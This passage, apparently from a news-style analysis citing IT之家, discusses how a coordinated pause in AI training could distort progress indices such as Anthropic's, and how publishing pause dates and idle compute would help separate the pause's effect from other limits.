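The same distortion could affect Anthropic's own index, and IT之家 notes that a coordinated slowdown would be expected to change the figures. Companies could make the effect easier to remove by publishing the dates of each pause and how much computing they left idle. If progress returns to its old speed after training resumes, the pause probably caused the dip, but if progress stays slow while the numbers of staff and chips keep growing, one of the limits in the table is more likely the cause.
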